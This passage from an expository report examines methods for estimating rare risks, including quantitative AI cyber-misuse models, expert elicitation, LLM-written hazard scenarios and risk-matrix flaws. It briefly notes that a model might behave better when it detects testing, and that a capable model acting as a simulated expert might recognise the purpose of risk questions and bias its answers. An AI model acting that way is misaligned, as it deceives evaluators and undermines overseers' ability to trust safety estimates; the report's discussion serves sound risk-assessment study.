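Other evidence can improve on testing alone. Years of use elsewhere count towards the total hours if the program faced similar conditions and somebody would have noticed and recorded its failures. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input, which no amount of testing could do, but the specification may be wrong.

A proof is most useful for a simple backup. Suppose the main control program fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor is 99% sure that a much simpler backup contains no fault at all. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

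0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

Multiplying the probability that the main program fails on a demand by the probability that the backup contains a fault is easier to defend than multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs. The backup either contains a fault or doesn't, regardless of which demand makes the main program fail. The assessor's doubts about the two programs may still be linked, for instance if one engineer wrote both specifications.

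The targets are also often less extreme than those for aircraft. For an emergency shutdown system that must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would be enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and he warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

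Industries also add requirements that involve no probabilities, such as the rule that no single failure may bring down an airliner. Touzet and colleagues found both probabilistic and deterministic requirements in all five sectors they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They want the same for AI, but think current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees.

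AI developers therefore depend heavily on testing. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent test conversations, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is three in 10,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could then have up to 3,000 bad ones. The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

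An analyst who reports a probability of one in a billion has assumed that the analysis contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the probability in the report. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

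The report provides only the first factor, P(X given A). In their example, that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. This gives

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

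Ord and colleagues argue that one in a thousand is not too high an estimate of the chance that a risk assessment is flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions come from honest error, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, despite good reasons to be careful. These comparisons are loose, since neither medical papers nor drug charts are risk assessments, but it would be surprising if risk analysts were thousands of times more reliable.

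Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument by dividing it into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model includes the asteroid's position and speed, and the calculation gives the chance of impact. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation has a 99.9% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has about a 98.8% chance of being sound, and most of the doubt comes from the model.

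A mistake could just as easily make an estimate of a moderate probability too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more. The correction for possible mistakes also matters much less when the original estimate is larger. Adding the same one in a million to a risk of 10% makes almost no difference.

Safety studies for particle colliders are a natural test case for assessing rare risks, because some people feared that colliders might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure can't be the overall probability of disaster, which must include the chance that the argument is wrong.

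A second, independent argument for safety helps much more than a lower probability estimate from the first. Physicists expect any black hole from a collider to evaporate at once. They also argue that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and that dense stars, which would have trapped any lasting black holes, still exist. Suppose each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a thousand when both are flawed, the flaws add only one in a billion to the risk.

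The formula's weak point is P(X given not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for illustration and acknowledge that it is very hard to estimate. If it were one in a million, the estimated risk in their example would be about two in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. To choose between these values, an assessor must judge how dangerous the activity would seem without the argument, which is close to the plausibility judgement the calculation was meant to replace.

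The correction does not always overturn an exclusion. The engineers at the petrol depot estimated that an airliner would hit it once in ten million years. If they saw a 1% chance that this estimate was flawed, and thought that the true rate would then be once in 100,000 years, their overall estimate would be about once in five million years, still well below their limit of once in a million years.

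### Numbers for AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI has no failure records like those kept for valves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes using expert estimates linked to test scores instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Staff at SaferAI, a research organisation, developed the method, and specialists from companies, universities and other institutes worked with them on the cyber paper.

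The researchers had to screen scenarios before quantifying any, because combining their lists of attackers, targets and methods would have produced 560. They favoured kinds of attack that had happened before and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Their finding that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore can't be taken as typical of cyberattacks in general.

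For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With invented figures, 100 groups that each make ten attempts, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage would cost their victims

100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year.

Suppose AI raises these to 120 groups, 15 attempts per group, a 3% success rate and $600,000 in damage per success. The expected damage is then $32.4 million, more than three times the original figure, although none of the four inputs has risen by more than half.

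The figures for a world without AI come from police and government reports, security companies, news coverage and past cases. A specialist reviewed each of the nine sets. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the team gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that he could spot these changes, not that the other nine figures were right.

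No comparable data exist for the effect of AI, so the team asked experts to infer it from two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software weaknesses. An expert might estimate the chance that a criminal group could write a certain piece of malware using a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but nothing harder. The team repeated the question for about five difficulty levels and filled in the values between them.

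In one form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies in the range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. This structure is meant to reduce overconfidence and expose disagreements. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each of a single expert's ranges, multiplies the values through the steps of the attack, and repeats this many times across the experts. The result is a spread of possible damages rather than a single figure.

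The procedure can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. Nine experts completed it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team used language models instructed to answer as particular kinds of specialist, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts' but often much lower figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers. They also put the total risk lower and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and more as the tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the powerful future systems that most worry regulators.

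The methodology paper describes the approach as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. Applying the method shows that it is workable, but validating its estimates would require comparing them with what later happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to do this well. They report that the simulated experts gave similar answers when the team swapped one set of tasks for the other, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

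Some known gaps probably make the totals too low. The ranges reflect uncertainty about average values, so they may miss rare attacks that cause enormous damage. The models also leave out routes that nobody listed and the likelihood that more groups will attack once success becomes easier. On the other hand, an attacker in these models must complete every listed step, and the team assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, which would overstate the risk wherever safeguards work.

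### Coarse bands and insurers' estimates

Where experts can't give even a rough figure for each step, they may still be able to choose an order of magnitude. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity. They look for hazards by reviewing a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

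Assessors estimate the probabilities using their judgement, informed by tests and analysis of the system. Bands show that the estimates are rough, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors combine them. If they multiply the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows, and each band covers a factor of ten, the product covers a factor of 1,000, for example from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Test results can help assessors estimate whether the capability exists. They are much less useful for estimating how often people would misuse it, so nobody has a good way to check that estimate.

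*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with disasters that are left out of the calculation because nobody has imagined them. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The groups would repeat this regularly so that more disasters are imagined before they happen.

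Carpenter and colleagues cite as a precedent an exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme. Insurers received a description of a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, including the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. They had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote don't require an estimate of how likely the bomb is. The exercise is therefore good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but not that they can estimate its probability.

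Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model of disasters that arrive at random and cause losses of random size. Under their assumptions, the process produces better estimates than relying only on past events. They also find that the writers and the underwriters should work independently, which seems wise because writers may become attached to their own stories. The detail in those stories could still raise the underwriters' estimates, as it seems to have done for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Some underwriters should therefore make an estimate for the broad type of disaster before reading the stories. The model does not show how accurate real underwriters would be about AI, and they would have no claims records to check their estimates against.

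### Unsolved problems in AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues regard validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a model of flood damage against records of floods, but AI risk models mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened and that the models are meant to help prevent. Wisakanto and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who was lead author on both the methodology and the cyber paper, also co-wrote the workshop report, so these criticisms come partly from people who build the models.

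They suggest checking parts of a model when it is impossible to check the whole. For example, researchers could give an AI system to some novice hackers but not others, and compare the difference in their success with a prediction from the model, which they would need to record before seeing the result. Such a trial could test the estimate for one step of an attack, but not the estimate of how many people would attempt it. Modellers can also vary each input to see whether the answer changes much. This shows which errors would matter, but not whether the inputs contain any.

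The comparison with a world without AI is also becoming harder. As attackers adopt AI in ways that investigators can't see, researchers will have fewer recent attacks that they know did not involve it. Incident records rarely include what AI contributed. Researchers may eventually have to rely on controlled trials for both the case with AI and the case without it.

Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modellers could include such links, but each one needs its own estimate, and there may be no data for it. The number of possible links also grows quickly, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Workshop participants therefore doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate.

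No risk model covers every scenario, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of the totals are effectively lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a company compare safeguards or show that a risk is too high, but it cannot show that a risk is acceptably low. A developer needs to establish that before releasing an AI model, and Anthropic claimed it in its verdicts.

With simulated experts, developers would be using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, which creates a further problem. The estimates reflect what the models learned in training, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Jackson and colleagues do not reject simulated experts, since suitable humans are scarce and expensive, but they want human oversight and much better evidence of accuracy.

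They expect the field to need several models of the same risk, as climate science does. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would prevent the most. Such agreement is useful if the modellers worked from different evidence. If the modellers questioned the same few experts about the same test scores, their models could all be wrong for the same reason.

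## How consistently people and language models rate scenarios

Every method described so far relies at some point on someone's rating of a scenario. The raters may disagree, they may agree and still be wrong, or their list may omit the scenario that later causes the harm. At Buncefield, a survey would have shown that the operators and the regulator agreed about the danger of pool fires, but it would not have covered a vapour cloud from an overfilled tank, because nobody had listed that scenario.

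Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy or omissions, because researchers only have to ask several people the same question. To check accuracy, they also need to know what happened afterwards, and to check for omissions, they need to find scenarios that nobody mentioned.

### Agreement among car-safety engineers

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested how far specialists agree when they apply ISO 26262, the car-safety standard. Twelve engineers, eight of whom had taken part in the standard's technical committee discussions, worked in three groups of four. Each group rated the severity, exposure and controllability of two events involving a driverless pod with no steering wheel and a top speed of 25 km/h: the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should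 not. Together, the three ratings give an integrity level, from QM (ordinary quality management, with no special safety requirements) through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

The groups rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds. Khastgir and colleagues moved people between groups after the first and third rounds, and handed out written rules for severity and controllability before the third.

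| Round | Written rules | Levels for the collision | Levels for the unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | All different, up to two levels apart | All different, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In round 2, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough for the collision, while the other two wanted the second-strictest level. So they disagreed about whether the event needs special safety work at all. All three had given the collision the highest severity, so they must have differed over exposure or controllability.

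The rules did not help at first. The groups in round 3 had the same members as in round 2, but their levels still did not converge. Khastgir and colleagues had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out details such as the type of collision, and the engineers filled the gaps with their own assumptions. There were no rules for exposure because Khastgir and colleagues and the other specialists they consulted were almost certain that everyone would choose the top rating, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability.

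By round 4 all three groups assigned level A to the unintended braking, but one still rated its severity a step higher than the others did. This is possible because the standard's table can give the same level to a mild event that is fairly hard to control and a more serious event that is easy to control.

It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed to the agreement in round 4. Each round produced only three levels per event, no group worked without the rules, and the engineers had discussed the same events three times before round 4. Round 1 provides the best evidence of disagreement because the groups had not yet exchanged members. That disagreement is consistent with the wide spread of estimates in the ASSURANCE project.

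### Agreement on a wrong answer

If the rules covered every detail, all the groups would look up the same row of the table and agree perfectly, but their ratings would be only as accurate as the table. For example, one part of the controllability rules covers a pod that can brake fairly hard and is less than 6 metres and less than one second from an obstacle. At 11 to 16 km/h, the table puts the pod in the class where at least 99% of people can avoid harm. Below 11 km/h, it puts the pod in a worse class, where the figure is 90%. This seems the wrong way round, since a slower vehicle with the same brakes and time to collision can stop more easily.

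Khastgir and colleagues told the engineers not to question the rules, so careful engineers would have agreed on this rating whether or not it was right. The researchers left the validity of the rules to later work. They also cite a review of quantitative risk analyses, which concluded that prescribing one method would make results more comparable but would not show that they were accurate.

People can also agree because they share an incentive. Khastgir and colleagues observe that carmakers always lean towards lower integrity levels, because higher ones make development much more expensive. If every group in a company lowers its ratings for this reason, agreement between groups gives no reassurance. A reviewer from outside the industry might be more useful, even though the ratings would probably differ more.

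### What a list leaves out

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people react when part of a list is missing. They used a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for the main kinds of cause and a last branch for "all other problems". Some versions left out several main branches. People who saw these versions should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they moved far too little of it. Fischhoff and colleagues describe them as "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

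An invented example shows what the correct adjustment would be. Suppose people who see the full tree give the battery 30%, the fuel system 25%, the ignition 20%, the starter motor 15% and everything else 10%. If the ignition and the starter motor are missing from the tree, "everything else" should rise to

10% + 20% + 15% = 45%.

Someone who puts it at 15% has failed to account for most of the missing causes. In a safety assessment, this would make the listed scenarios look like nearly the whole risk, and the team would see little reason to search for more.

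Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. Splitting a hazard can therefore distort a screening decision in either direction. Engineers who apply a frequency limit may drop all the pieces, as with the 252 versions of one tank overflow, while engineers who rely on their own judgment may give the hazard too much weight.

One way to estimate how much a list omits is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all there are. The estimated total is then

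40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 50 different scenarios, which leaves about ten that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because if one team finds a scenario hard to imagine, the other is likely to miss it too, especially if both studied the same textbooks.

A more direct check is to keep the list and compare it with the incidents that follow. If a site records 20 incidents over ten years and 15 were on the list, the list covered 75% of them. Most of those incidents would be small leaks and stuck valves, though, so even perfect coverage would be little evidence that the list includes the causes of a rare explosion.

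### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write long lists of scenarios very cheaply, which might reduce omissions if enough of the entries make sense. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same instructions and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. Each model had to produce a complete worksheet for a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study without human help, and the researchers compared the results with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

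All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were "semantically valid", which presumably means that the cause, deviation and consequence made sense together. Both results can hold because similarly worded scenarios can mean very different things. "The outlet valve closes and the pressure rises" shares nearly all its words with "the outlet valve opens and the pressure rises", but only the first makes sense for an ordinary vessel.

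Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the top of the validity range, an engineer would have had to read all 34 to find about 13 good ones. That could be worthwhile if some of the 13 were new to the engineer, but similarity to an expert's worksheet can't show whether they were. The most valuable scenario on the list would be one that the experts overlooked, yet it would lower the similarity score.

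Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported much better results with GPT-4o in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding unsafe commands and interactions between parts of a system, as well as parts that break. Given a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system from the STPA handbook, the model wrote 50 unsafe commands, such as braking too late after a rejected take-off, and 50 "loss scenarios" that explain how a hazard could arise.

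People familiar with STPA gave each item one of three labels, based on a scheme from an early test of ChatGPT by Diemert and Weber (2023), *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*

| Label | Unsafe commands | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The 98% success rate for loss scenarios depends on counting scenarios about unrelated hazards as correct. The list of hazards in the instructions included some from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 concerned these unrelated hazards, and the judges labelled all 22 "correct and useful". Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario need not involve a particular command. But they had defined an incorrect scenario as one that is unrelated to the system or its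 environment, and a satellite's communication error has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. If those 22 count as incorrect, the success rate falls to 27 out of 50, or 54%.

Some of the remaining scenarios are correct mainly because they contain so little detail. One reads "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity", which hardly adds anything to the hazard it is meant to explain. An engineer could not do much with this scenario, even though a judge could not fairly call it wrong. The results for unsafe commands are more informative, since all of those commands concerned the braking system.

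In a separate test, GPT-4o matched hazards in the handbook to the losses they could lead to. For a radiation-therapy machine, half the links it proposed counted as errors because they were not in the handbook. One of them connected exposing a bystander to radiation needlessly with physical injury to a patient or bystander, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue convincingly that the handbook should have included it. A model's score against an expert's answers can therefore be too low as well as too high, and someone has to examine the disagreements to find out which.

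### Plausibility as precedent

Past incidents offer a standard that does not depend on a judge's opinion. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily sent to NASA. The paper's system describes an incident as a set of factors, such as icing, night and a failed component, plus an outcome and a short narrative. It rates a combination of factors as plausible to the extent that its parts have occurred before with the same outcome.

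Suppose a scenario combines icing and night flying with an emergency landing. The three parts to look up are icing alone, night alone, and the two together. If the reports contain emergency landings in icing and emergency landings at night, but none in icing at night, two of the three parts have a precedent. A part counts the same whether it occurred once or a thousand times, and Mascia and colleagues state that the score is not a probability.

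The paper presents two versions of the formula as equal, but they give different results. One divides the number of parts with a precedent by the total number of parts, which gives 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. The other calculates the share separately for single factors and for pairs, then adds the results, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. Reproducing a score would require knowing which version was used.

Both versions also give higher scores for irrelevant detail. If no report links an emergency landing to a certain new kind of software fault, a scenario with that fault alone scores zero. Adding "at night", which does have a precedent, raises the score to 0.33 or 0.5, although a software fault at night is rarer than the same fault at any hour. People make a similar mistake when they judge a detailed story more probable than a broad one. An analyst should therefore compare scores only between scenarios with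 the same number of factors, and should look separately at any factor that has no precedent.

This kind of score would have helped with a danger like Buncefield, provided the database included the earlier explosions abroad. It is least useful for a new danger, because a low score may only mean that nobody has seen the scenario yet. NASA's reports also underrepresent the worst accidents, because people who die in a crash cannot submit a report.

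Mascia and colleagues tested three small language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-3.5. An output counted as valid if it followed the required format, used only permitted values and had the requested outcome. A computer can check this, and no expert judged whether the scenarios made sense. The version they chose for further tests, Llama with three real reports as examples, failed the check 13% of the time. When a separate algorithm chose the factors and Llama wrote only the narrative, no outputs failed.

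They measured realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar of 1,993 real reports that they had set aside. On a scale from 0 (identical factors) to 1 (no factors in common), the chosen version averaged 0.54. For example, a scenario would score 0.54 if it and the nearest report contained 13 distinct factors in total and shared six of them. Specialised algorithms did about equally well, and random choice did worse.

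The comparison shows whether each generated scenario resembles a real report, but not which kinds of event the system has missed. A system that described the same ordinary bird strike every time could score very well for realism while missing almost everything else. To find omissions, researchers would have to start from the real reports and check whether the system had generated anything similar. Mascia and colleagues also acknowledge that a plausible scenario may resemble no past report, and that experts could recognise such scenarios even though the measure would miss them.

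### Language models as judges of plausibility

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to look for combinations of policies that might reduce harms from AI in the news, such as political manipulation. The model rewrote short stories set in the United States in 2029 as if certain policies were in force, then rated each story from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. If a story scored below 3 for plausibility, the researchers dropped that combination of policies.

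The instructions define plausibility as likelihood by the date of the story, given current trends. The judge must also consider whether the story is coherent and whether the technology and regulation it assumes are feasible. No point on the scale has a probability attached. A rating of 4 might therefore mean that the harm will probably happen, or only that the story is coherent and breaks no known constraint.

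A judge that can't tell how plausible a story is should answer 3 by default, which is the lowest passing score. Fewer than one in a thousand cases failed. The stories may have been good, but a screen that passes every doubtful case would also produce a very low failure rate.

The instructions describe five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor of communication, but a single call to one model produces all five sets of scores. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people, because the same training shaped every answer and the model has the earlier scores as input when it writes the later ones.

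Barnett and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of members of the public, who rated stories on a scale from "not plausible" to "extremely plausible". In the first set, six or seven people rated each of 234 stories. They barely agreed, with an average reliability of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the main test, 109 people each rated six stories from a set of 18, which gave about 36 ratings per story. The correlation between the model's scores and these people's ratings was 0.616 for plausibility and 0.794 for severity.

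It may seem odd that a model can match people who do not agree with each other. The explanation is that individual differences partly cancel out in an average. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over n people as

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With r = 0.07, the reliability of the average rating is about 0.31 for six people and 0.73 for 36. The average of 36 ratings is therefore fairly stable, even though one person's rating barely predicts another's. Averaging the ratings of four or five engineers would not provide much of this benefit if they agreed as little as these people did.

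The correlation of 0.616 means the model's scores account for about 38% of the variation in the average ratings. With only 18 stories, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. A correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of the scores. A judge who rated every story exactly one point lower than the public would have a perfect correlation, but in a screen with a fixed cut-off would drop many stories that the public would keep.

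The match also shows only that the model can partly predict what the public finds plausible. Members of the public have no special knowledge of what will happen by 2029, and they may have used "plausible" in a different sense from the one in the model's instructions. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their harm results, which concern perceived rather than actual harm.

Researchers could use the date to test the ratings by checking, at the end of 2029, whether the harms in stories rated 4 had occurred more often than those in stories rated 2. They would have to decide now what counts as an occurrence, because a story about an invented reporter in an invented town cannot come true exactly as written. They could also ask the judges for probabilities and later check whether harms given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

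### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results concern models that newer ones have overtaken. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models in the aviation study were small even when the study appeared in August 2026. Barnett and colleagues compared o3-mini with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini, but the changes in score after a policy did not differ significantly. The choice of model could therefore alter which scenarios pass a fixed cut-off, even when the models' scores identify the same policies as helpful.

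None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the low share of valid scenarios that Lee and colleagues found does not establish a limit on what those models can do. Those models would probably make fewer obvious mistakes about valves and pressures, but a better model would not fix a lenient judge, an incomplete answer key or a score that depends on precedent.

A model may also give inconsistent results for the same input. *AI in HAZOP*, an article from the process-safety vendor SynergenOG, describes a 2026 pilot study that gave models the same safety-critical scenarios three times. The models answered reliably, but the quality of their hazard identification changed from run to run. A single run would not show this, so it makes sense to repeat the run and check what appears only some of the time. A scenario that appears in one run out of five may be an error or a danger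 that the other four runs missed.

In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had experts review a model's analysis of a portable water plant for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. This at least separates omissions from errors. A stronger test of a new model would mix its scenarios with some written by engineers and a few deliberate mistakes, and ask judges to label each one without knowing its source. The deliberate mistakes would show how careful the judges were, and would have revealed the carelessness of a panel that accepted satellite faults in an analysis of aircraft brakes.

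## Qualitative screening and quantitative assessment compared

Raters who disagree about whether a scenario is plausible might try to settle the matter by calculating its risk, which requires data that qualitative rating does not. The calculation starts from the same list of scenarios, so it cannot recover one that nobody wrote down.

| | Qualitative screening | Quantitative assessment |
|---|---|---|
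| Needs | A list of scenarios and people who know the system | The same list, plus failure rates and a model of how failures combine |
| Shows | Which scenarios deserve more work, and why | How often a harm might happen, and which safeguard would reduce it most |
| Common failures | Raters drop what they can't picture, or give very different risks the same label | Analysts leave out causes they have no data for, or treat linked failures as independent |
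| Ways to check it | Compare separate teams' lists, and compare the list with later incidents | Compare parts of the model with failure records, and vary each input |

Many organisations use something in between, a risk matrix of likelihood and severity categories, which looks like a rough calculation.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many people believe that the ranking from a matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) points out. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that it often doesn't. (He later wrote the critique of terrorism risk analysis with Brown.)

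The simplest matrix is enough to show the problem. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each scale has a single dividing line at 0.5. A scenario rates "low" if it falls in the lower half of both scales, "high" if it falls in the upper half of both, and "medium" otherwise. Risk is likelihood times severity. Compare two scenarios:

0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, rated low

0.51 × 0.05 = 0.0255, rated medium

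The scenario with the lower rating has about eight times the risk, so a team that studied only "medium" and "high" scenarios would drop the riskier one and keep the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this "risk inversion" and gives another of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard to rate environmental hazards such as a fuel leak.

Moving the dividing lines to 0.4 would put these two scenarios in the right order but reverse others. For example, a scenario at 0.39 and 0.39 would rate below one at 0.41 and 0.05.

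The matrix performs even worse when severe events are also rare, as they often are in safety work, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such risks. Suppose every scenario's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. With the lines at 0.5, the scenarios rated "low" all have a risk between 0.125 and about 0.14, and those rated "medium" all have a risk below 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium scenario wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

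He also worked out the conditions a matrix must meet to keep its top and bottom ratings in the right order. One is that no top-rated cell shares an edge with a bottom-rated cell. Two scenarios on either side of a shared edge can have almost the same likelihood but differ in severity, and the more severe one then has the larger risk, even if it is in the bottom-rated cell.

The two-by-two grid meets this condition because every "high" scenario has a risk above 0.25 and every "low" one has a risk below it. But a "medium" scenario can have any risk from 0 to 0.5, so its rating doesn't show whether it is riskier than a "low" one. If scenarios are spread evenly over the grid, only one pair in eight consists of a "high" and a "low" scenario. Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs.

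### Reasons to keep the matrix

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that matrices can mislead but thinks they work well in a workshop. They keep participants on track and present complicated information compactly, and the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also argues that the critics' findings are valid mainly within the scope of their own studies, because a badly defined matrix examined apart from the information people put into it does not represent real use.

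The two-by-two grid divides each scale into equal halves, but many matrices use bands that each cover a factor of ten. Suppose assessors number these bands from the bottom and rate each scenario by adding its two band numbers. A scenario rated one step below another can still have up to ten times the other's risk, but scenarios rated at least two steps apart will always be in the right order. Such a matrix can separate obviously large risks from obviously small ones, which is most of what screening requires.

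The guarantee fails where a band has no outer limit. If the top severity band starts at one death, a scenario that would kill one person falls in the same band as one that would kill a million. The US military matrix has a similar problem in its corners, where it rates both improbable catastrophic events and frequent negligible events "medium".

A team could get Talbot's other benefits without the coloured grid by having the same discussion and recording its two ratings separately. Prince (2005), in *Developing and Using Risk Matrices*, warned that safety engineers often build and use matrices incorrectly. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

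### One frequency and two verdicts

A team can avoid the matrix by comparing a scenario's frequency with a screening threshold, but the resulting yes-or-no label may still depend on a choice that nobody recorded. Suppose that experts are 90% sure a scenario's frequency lies between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ per year, or between once in 100 million years and once in 100,000. An analyst represents this with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the frequency. The median, which the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below, is

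√(10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

The mean is higher because the large values pull it up. The top of the range is 1,000 times the bottom, and a 90% range covers about 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 2.1. The mean is then

3.2 × 10⁻⁷ × e^(2.1² ÷ 2) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

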